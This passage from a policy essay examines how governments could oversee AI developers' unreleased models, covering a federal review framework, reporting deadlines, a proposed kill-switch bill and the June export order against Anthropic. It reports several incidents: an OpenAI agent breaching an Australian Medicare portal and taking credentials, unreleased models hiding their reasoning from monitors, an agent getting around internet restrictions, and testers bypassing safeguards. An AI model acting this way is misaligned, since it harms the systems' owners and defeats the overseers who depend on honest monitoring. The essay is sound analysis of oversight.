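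The senators worried about too much intervention as well as too little. They argued that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. None of their questions was specifically about a developer's own use of an unreleased model.

One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), his office called the administration's responses to new models "haphazard." If even Warner had not learned the rules, few other legislators are likely to have known them. But the letter does not prove that he didn't know them, because legislators sometimes ask in public about things they already know in private, as Wyden did when he questioned Clapper. The 30 days ran out in early September, and CBS News reported soon afterwards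 that the White House had not indicated when it might publish the framework.

Months earlier, in April, OpenAI and Anthropic had held separate classified briefings on their new hacking-capable models for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. It is encouraging that the companies gave these briefings without any reported obligation, but this also let them decide when to speak and what to present.

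Anthropic gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May. An aide who attended said it had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the best American models so that they could find and fix weaknesses. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, members also discussed competition with China, safeguards for advanced models, and Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department.

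These are reasonable topics for a homeland security committee, but neither of the two people who described the session mentioned questions about Anthropic's own use of Mythos. A demonstration of a model's ability to find flaws naturally leads people to ask who else should have it.

Closed briefings do not always reassure legislators, even those in the president's party. After another session in April, on models whose safeguards users had bypassed, Republican Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary," and his fellow Republican Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind."

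Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the framework. The administration could resist by claiming the same privileges it has claimed in the records suit. Lau and colleagues note that Senator Ed Markey suggested after the election that Democrats would issue a large number of subpoenas.

Congress may also have leverage over GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate repairs to software weaknesses. The order called for it, and the White House launched it in July. Protect Democracy says that GOLD EAGLE's information-sharing depends on temporary legal protections that Congress must keep renewing. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Congress could therefore ask for the programme's terms before extending the protections.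 This leverage resembles its power over agency budgets, but withholding renewal could damage the country's cyber defences.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, in the administration's next attempt at coordination, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Defense Department's technology chief, Emil Michael.

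The force has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. The White House said the force was formally established at its first meeting, on October 15, which would make the deadline February 12.

At that meeting the force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. CNA reported that Michael would develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such warnings could fill part of the gap that Axios found in the framework, but they would not necessarily reach the public.

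Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reports. To show why they might be needed, he cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent it from happening again, according to MeriTalk (2026). This would be stronger evidence of quiet correction if Anthropic or the State Department had confirmed what changed.

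The force also oversees the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September. Its members met the companies' representatives on December 3. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the accord easier to check, but the government still has not announced a penalty for missing them.

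### Whether the review reaches internal use

Like the review in the American AI Security Act, this one is timed to a model's release, so nothing would trigger it for a model that a company uses only internally. The company could still ask the government to examine the model, since the order covers models "under development," but it would have little incentive to.

Even when a company plans a release, the review may begin late. GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview both came out before the framework existed, but a 30-day review ending on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have missed the first 12 days of the model's six weeks of internal use. A similar review of GPT-4 would have missed roughly the first five of six months.

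One reported provision could restrict internal use of a model once its review starts. Axios reported on August 4 that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, and that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs. Two days later, Nolan wrote in Fortune that this seemed to suggest a company's own staff would face restrictions on using the model during the government's evaluation.

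That rule would matter because it would briefly slow the research that makes internal models valuable, but the evidence for it is weak. Nolan was interpreting one sentence in Axios, whose sources had been briefed on a document that companies could not copy. The sentence does not specify whose employees it means. The executive order calls for protections against insider risk when the government has access to a model, so the limits might apply to government reviewers. They might also apply only to the copy under review, leaving the company free to use another.

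If Nolan is right, the rule still gives companies a reason to submit a model late, after their researchers have had most of the benefit. The restriction would end within 30 days and would apply only to models that the company submitted.

The White House Accord may cover more internal use than the framework does. Crowell & Moring describe controls that monitor models during training as well as deployment, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An auditor checking those controls could examine a model long before its release. What auditors can examine will depend largely on what the companies allow, since the companies will hire them.

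The need for such checks appears to be growing. In November, Axios reported warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given explanations meant to mislead human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays the report, which drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outsiders cannot test the models, but if the warnings are accurate, a company that responsibly withholds a dangerous model could also be removing it from the government's review.

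### Has the review reassured anyone?

The administration has shown some interest in using the framework to win public approval. Semafor reported that at the August 4 briefing, officials told companies they would promote the framework at a public event later that month but would not publish it. This is close to what one would expect from the legitimation argument.

Developers can benefit in the same way. In early September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman said that the company had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive." CBS News points out that neither the companies nor the government must publish the results or say who took part. Readers could not tell from Altman's comment what the reviewers had tested or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result. AISI, by contrast, published its unfavourable finding about Astra's behaviour in simulations.

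Officials seem able to influence developers in private. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration. This happened before the framework was finished, so it was not a result of the review, but it suggests that the officials now reviewing models are willing to ask for changes. The senators complained that outsiders could not judge whether such interventions were justified.

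So far, the secrecy seems to have produced more suspicion than reassurance. It has led to a lawsuit and drawn criticism from several sides of the debate. In a CBS News poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that companies used AI appropriately. The poll asked about policy in general, however, and most of the framework's public critics are specialists or politicians. Business customers who know little about the dispute may still be impressed that a model has passed a government review.

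The lawsuit could settle some of the argument about how the review works. But Protect Democracy did not ask for test results, so even if it won completely, the public would still not know whether the reviewers had found a serious problem in any model or persuaded a developer to fix it.

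## Whether reporting cycles can keep pace with internal AI progress

A 30-day review is useful only if the model at the end still resembles the one the reviewers started with. Monthly and quarterly reporting can roughly keep up with the pace of progress measured in 2026, but annual oversight cannot. Much faster research would make quarterly reporting too slow as well, though there is little sign of that yet. The best-documented delay so far happened because OpenAI did not notice what its model had done and then waited a month to tell the victim, not because research moved too fast.

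### How much a model changes between reports

Researchers often track progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Several estimates from 2026, including Anthropic's and AISI's, suggest that these horizons double about every four months.

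If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. If research ran *k* times faster, the factor would be 2^(*kt*/*d*). The table uses a four-month doubling time. It assumes that a clearance takes six months, since the background investigation for a Top Secret clearance often takes several months.

| Oversight step | Interval | Growth in time horizon at the 2026 pace | Growth if research ran ten times faster |
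|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding after an emergency covert action | 48 hours | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 days | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Federal review of a covered frontier model | 30 days | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Summary of internal risks under SB 53 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| New security clearance | 6 months (assumed) | 2.8 times | 33,000 times |
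| Intelligence budget authorisation | 12 months | 8 times | 1 billion times |

The billion-fold figure is not a forecast. Shortages of chips or of time to run experiments would slow progress long before then.

At the 2026 pace, a developer whose internal model could complete 16-hour tasks at one quarterly report would have one that could complete 27-hour tasks by the next. A competent overseer could probably cope with that. But a committee that relied on the annual budget cycle would face a very different model after a year, one that could complete 128-hour tasks, equivalent to more than three weeks of full-time work.

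These results depend on the doubling time. If it were three months, time horizons would double between quarterly reports and grow 16-fold between annual ones. If it were six months, they would grow about 1.4-fold between quarterly reports and fourfold between annual ones. Time horizons are also an imperfect guide to danger because they are measured on test tasks, and because even a small increase could matter a great deal if it let a model do something dangerous for the first time.

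### What faster research would do

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the model can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. To produce the figures, the company used its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

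That rise took six months, so a quarterly report could have shown it halfway through. But SB 53 does not specify what developers must disclose about how they use their internal models, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a company could leave such a figure out of its summary.

The 26% is a share of the work and does not show how much faster the work goes. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly or to speed up nearly all of it.

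If research ran ten times faster, each quarter would bring 30 months of progress at today's pace. That is seven and a half doublings, or about 180-fold growth, between one quarterly summary and the next. By the time an official had read a summary, the company would long since have replaced the model it described.

Current evidence points to a much smaller effect. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were still too weak to cause such an acceleration. OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from speeding up as much. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd likewise thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but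 probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

Outsiders will struggle to tell if this changes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to the company. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers could see that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it. A cleared overseer could at least read the redacted parts and ask for the same measurements every month.

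### Twelve weeks to report a breach in Australia

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI never intended to release this model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the system, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

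OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier training and tests. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

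The agency also lost time. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month, he said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

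By Australian dates, the breach went unrecorded for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 days to report it. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.6 over those 83 days.

A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have cut the 29 days to three, but would not have shortened the first 54. California's 15-day rule probably would not have applied, since nobody died or was injured.

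Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company's account was still unreliable after the wait, since the September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things it had retrieved. Kwon has since accepted that it is "better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

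The Medicare breach was one of many security incidents involving OpenAI's agents. By the time of the hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations about such incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records for others.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Albanese has promised a bill, due in 2027, that would create this duty and an AI regulator able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The official recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). If Parliament sets a deadline, it will have to decide whether the time runs from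 the incident or from its discovery. A deadline that runs from the incident would push companies to look for breaches sooner, but it could punish an honest company for a breach that was hard to find.

### Reports triggered by changes in a model

Rules could require a developer to report whenever a model changes substantially, regardless of the date. Covert-action findings work similarly, because the president must sign one for each operation.

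Under the EU's code of practice, according to Kwon and Casper, developers must evaluate a model again when the computing power used to train or run it, or its access to tools, crosses certain thresholds. They must also update their report to the regulator when the model's capabilities change materially. If research accelerated, developers would have to report more often without any change in the law.

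The weakness is that the developer decides which changes are material. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. If a report were due only when a single change lengthened a model's time horizon by at least 25%, a company could double the horizon through fifteen improvements of 5% each (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1) without having to report. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one the overseer reviewed, so that the fifth improvement would trigger a report (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

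Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a company would find the measurement harder to dispute. But a trigger based only on training would miss some large gains. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can become much more capable when given more computing power while it works. They also warn that the best models may be approaching the top scores on the tests used to track automated research, which would make those tests less informative.

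Under one proposal, developers would report an internal model's test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The 90-day limit is a sensible precaution against a company that never describes an update as major.

More frequent reports would also require more reviewers. If each doubling of the time horizon triggered a review, one would be due about every four months at the 2026 pace. If research ran ten times faster, one would be due every 12 days, and two more would come due before a 30-day review was finished.

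### Continuous monitoring and resident overseers

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks because nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the model's activity and triggered an urgent staff review. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time alarms had since allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If OpenAI's account is right, better monitoring saved far more time than a stricter reporting deadline would have.

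Anthropic's figures show that this monitoring is largely automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Staff saw about 50 of the most serious cases.

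People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the number of agents grew tenfold and staff could still read only 50, they would read one in 20,000. That may be enough if the automated system ranks the cases well, but an overseer would need to test whether it does. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. An overseer could repeat such tests after major changes and receive the most serious alerts at the same time as the company's staff.

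An overseer who works at the company could also notice gradual changes that no alarm or trigger covers. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the embedded evaluators it has promised will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They will report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

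Residents should be able to report what they see to the government the same day, because they would save little time if they had to wait for permission. The government should also clear a pool of evaluators in advance. Otherwise, on the assumptions above, horizons could nearly triple while a replacement waited for a clearance.

### Pausing until the review ends

An automatic pause would stop a model from changing while reviewers examined it. Suppose that each doubling of the time horizon triggered a 30-day pause in all of a company's frontier research. At the 2026 pace, research would be paused about 20% of the time, and the horizon would double every five months instead of every four. If research ran ten times faster, there would be only 12 days of research between pauses. Research would then be paused about 71% of the time, but the horizon would still double every six weeks.

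The pause would therefore set a company back most when progress was fastest and oversight was hardest. The company would then also have the most to gain by arguing that a change had not triggered a review. A narrower rule could freeze only the new version and let staff keep using the last one that reviewers had approved. That would set the company back much less, though the older model could still help researchers prepare the next one.

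OpenAI has paused training and testing that involve tools for its most capable models, but it will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline. An automatic pause would instead make the developer bear the delay, which would encourage it to hand over records quickly. But reviewers would have less reason to hurry, and a small institute could hold up research for months because it lacked staff.

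## What cleared overseers could order a developer to stop

No American overseer has a clear legal power to stop a company from training or using a model that it does not release. Congress restrains secret agencies mainly through their budgets, and judges restrain surveillance because the government needs their permission, but an AI developer needs neither money from Congress nor permission from a judge. The European Commission can now order changes to general-purpose models, and bills in Congress would create comparable American powers. In June 2026 the Trump administration improvised such a power by using export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

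### What intelligence overseers can stop

Congress used its budget power to restrict aid to the contras through the Boland amendments, named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. Congress did not have to prove wrongdoing before it cut off military funding in October 1984, and only a later vote could restore it. But the amendments carried no criminal penalty of their own, and White House staff evaded them by raising money from foreign governments and private donors. An AI developer already has private money, so cutting off public funds might not stop it.

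The government can still stop buying from a company. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Four months later Anthropic released its most powerful models to date.

Legislators can also threaten to publish what they know. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the committee vote to disclose classified information if it thinks disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive branch wants it kept secret, the president has five days to object, personally and in writing. The committee can then refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and may overrule him. A senator who discloses secrets without following these steps risks censure or expulsion.

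But prosecutors cannot punish that senator for a speech in the chamber, because under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members may not be questioned elsewhere for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that the clause protected him for the reading, but not for arranging to have a private publisher print the papers.

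A legislator could use publicity against a private company too, by describing its dangerous internal model in a speech. The developer could not sue over the loss of a trade secret. The speech might alarm customers and investors, but the company could lawfully keep running the model. If the danger lay in a technique that others could copy, the speech would also spread that technique.

In 2009, Judge Walton of the FISA court barred the NSA from searching phone records. He could do so because the agency needed the court's approval to hold them. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to train a model, so a judge overseeing one would not have this power.

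Congress also could not give a new AI committee the power to issue orders. The Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had used, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law and presenting it to the president. Legislators could write the rules for stopping a model, but an official or a court would have to apply them.

### The European Commission's powers

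Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures that reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm in the EU.

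Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a company that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must let the company respond before imposing the fine, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Before requesting any measures, the Commission may open talks with the company and accept binding commitments instead. This procedure is fair to the company but probably too slow for an emergency.

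Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's place on the market. A developer that had never sold a model would have nothing to recall. It could also argue that the Act did not apply to it, because the Act exempts some purely internal uses. The Commission has a better case when a company uses a new version of a model that it already sells in Europe, since the Commission may be able to require safeguards for the model as a whole.

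### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would allow a much faster stop. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to suspend users' access to a system, stop running it or shut it down. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

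- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the secretary could act on an early warning, such as a model that had deceived its monitor. But this emergency power applies only after something has already happened, so an overseer who read a risk report and thought the safeguards were inadequate could not use it.

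A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would automatically fail. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

Defying an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about $164 million a day, so the larger fine would be about an eighth of its revenue. Its fines would take 90 days to reach $1.8 billion, the most that the EU could charge a company of that size at the 3% rate. A developer that expected its internal model to give it a decisive lead might choose to pay. The bill also lets the attorney general ask a court to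 intervene, which would be harder to ignore.

The bill may not cover the models that most need an overseer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The breach of Hugging Face began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

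The bill's text is open to dispute on both points. It defines a covered technology as one developed using computing that cost more than $100 million. Release matters only in deciding whether the company is covered, and a covered company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The government could argue that a company covered because of one product must obey orders about all of its expensive systems. The company would answer that the definition ties each company to the particular technology it sells.

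On testing, the government could argue that agents on the open internet have left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and OpenAI's evaluation would fit the ordinary meaning of that phrase. The secretary could fix the first gap without Congress, because the bill lets the department update its definitions of covered companies and technologies. The bill does not let the department update the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to amend the exclusion for tests.

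Critics object to the power itself. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately, and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do no more than the law requires. He is probably right about speed, since the Hugging Face breach was over in three days and OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after it ended. But an order could prevent a company from restarting the same system before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

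The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

### Bills that would make release conditional

Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, a developer could generally deploy a covered model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This requirement could stop a release for up to 60 days. After that, an unfinished review would no longer block the release, so a developer might gain by answering the agency's questions slowly. The law could prevent this by starting the review period only when the developer had delivered everything the agency needed.

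S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would instead bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A developer that withheld its records would delay its own product. Both bills tie the consequence to deployment, so a company that wanted to use a model only for research could avoid much of the pressure.

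### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

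The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the weakness as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that were already known.

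At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

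Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce regularly sends such letters to chipmakers that sell to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The requirement would last until Commerce changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Wilfully violating the export law can bring 20 years in prison.

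The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses only in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter did not specify the military-intelligence use. Answering a foreigner's question also probably does not count as exporting a model, because the user never receives the weights and export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot.

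Commerce could reply that rivals copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. A court might accept that argument, but Anthropic did not wait for a ruling. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The export-control statute makes such challenges harder by exempting these decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies, so challengers have to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

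Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Commerce had bypassed the consultation and public notice that the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and what would persuade Commerce to lift it. Lieu, one of the four, introduced his own bill five weeks later. He was willing to give the government more power, so his concern was evidently with how it had used the power it already had.

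Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

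The order therefore produced a quick correction, which private objections often fail to do. It is less clear that the problem justified an 18-day shutdown. Anthropic ran the one exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them reproduced it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also said in a signed letter that the threat was overstated. The government has not published the evidence that might show otherwise. Lutnick said only that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

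Suspicion of political motives made the lack of evidence more damaging. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to celebrate his earlier break with Anthropic. Sacks's account gives the government a legitimate reason. That reason and political motives could both have played a part, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

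The settlement is just as hard to judge. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

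In an August letter that Sen. Schiff's office posted, five Democratic senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns but objected that the process was opaque and unpredictable. They argued that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress fully informed. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative, and whether anyone records such demands. That last question may be the most important one for internal models, because when a company gives in to a private threat, there is no formal order for a court to review.

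The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, which was unusual for a measure aimed at a product already on sale. Rozenshtein argues that export law applies most clearly to model weights, since they are the technology itself, and employees are the people likely to handle them. Commerce's legal case may therefore have been stronger against internal use than against customers. But nationality is a poor guide to risk. A company could keep running a dangerous model with American staff, while the order might exclude the foreign researchers best able to fix it.

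| | European Commission | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Export-control letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
| Finding | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Risk of military-intelligence use; need for interim controls |
| Speed | No fixed timetable; talks may come first | Immediate | Immediate |
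| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $20 million a day | Fines; up to 20 years in prison |
| Appeal | EU courts | Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | No hearing promised; narrow court review |
| Model used only internally | Covered only if the AI Act applies to it | Unclear; tests excluded | Foreign staff lose access |

### When developers stop themselves

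In 2026 developers voluntarily stopped more internal work than any government made them stop. OpenAI shut down the model behind the Hugging Face breach in July. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused work with tools on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

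These pauses covered training and testing inside the company, which the June order mostly did not cover. Staff could also make the pauses narrower than an outsider could, because staff knew which system had failed. But the pauses generally followed an incident, and each company decided what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the hacking test before the breach but chose not to.

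A developer can decide not to release a model without pausing its internal use. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview after declining to sell it generally. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers but did not by itself limit its use by staff.

Competition also weakens voluntary restraint. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Companies might stop more readily if they could agree to stop together, but that could violate antitrust law. An amendment Representative Bob Latta proposed in the U.S. House in June would exempt companies that coordinate delays in training or release to reduce AI security risks. Rivals could also use the exemption to slow a competitor, so someone independent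 would need to check that the risk was real.

### Making a secret stop reviewable

Like Senator Rockefeller, a cleared overseer without the power to stop a model can only write a letter and keep a copy. But if the overseer has that power, the government could use secret orders to punish a company it disliked, favour a rival or demand changes for its own purposes, without the public knowing.

The June order became public because millions of people noticed that two products had disappeared. Anthropic announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Legislators and a customer could then challenge it. An order to stop using an internal model would cause no outage and harm no customers. Lieu's bill would require the company to notify the system's users, but if those users were all employees, the notice would stay inside the company. The law would therefore have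 to provide for any review of such an order.

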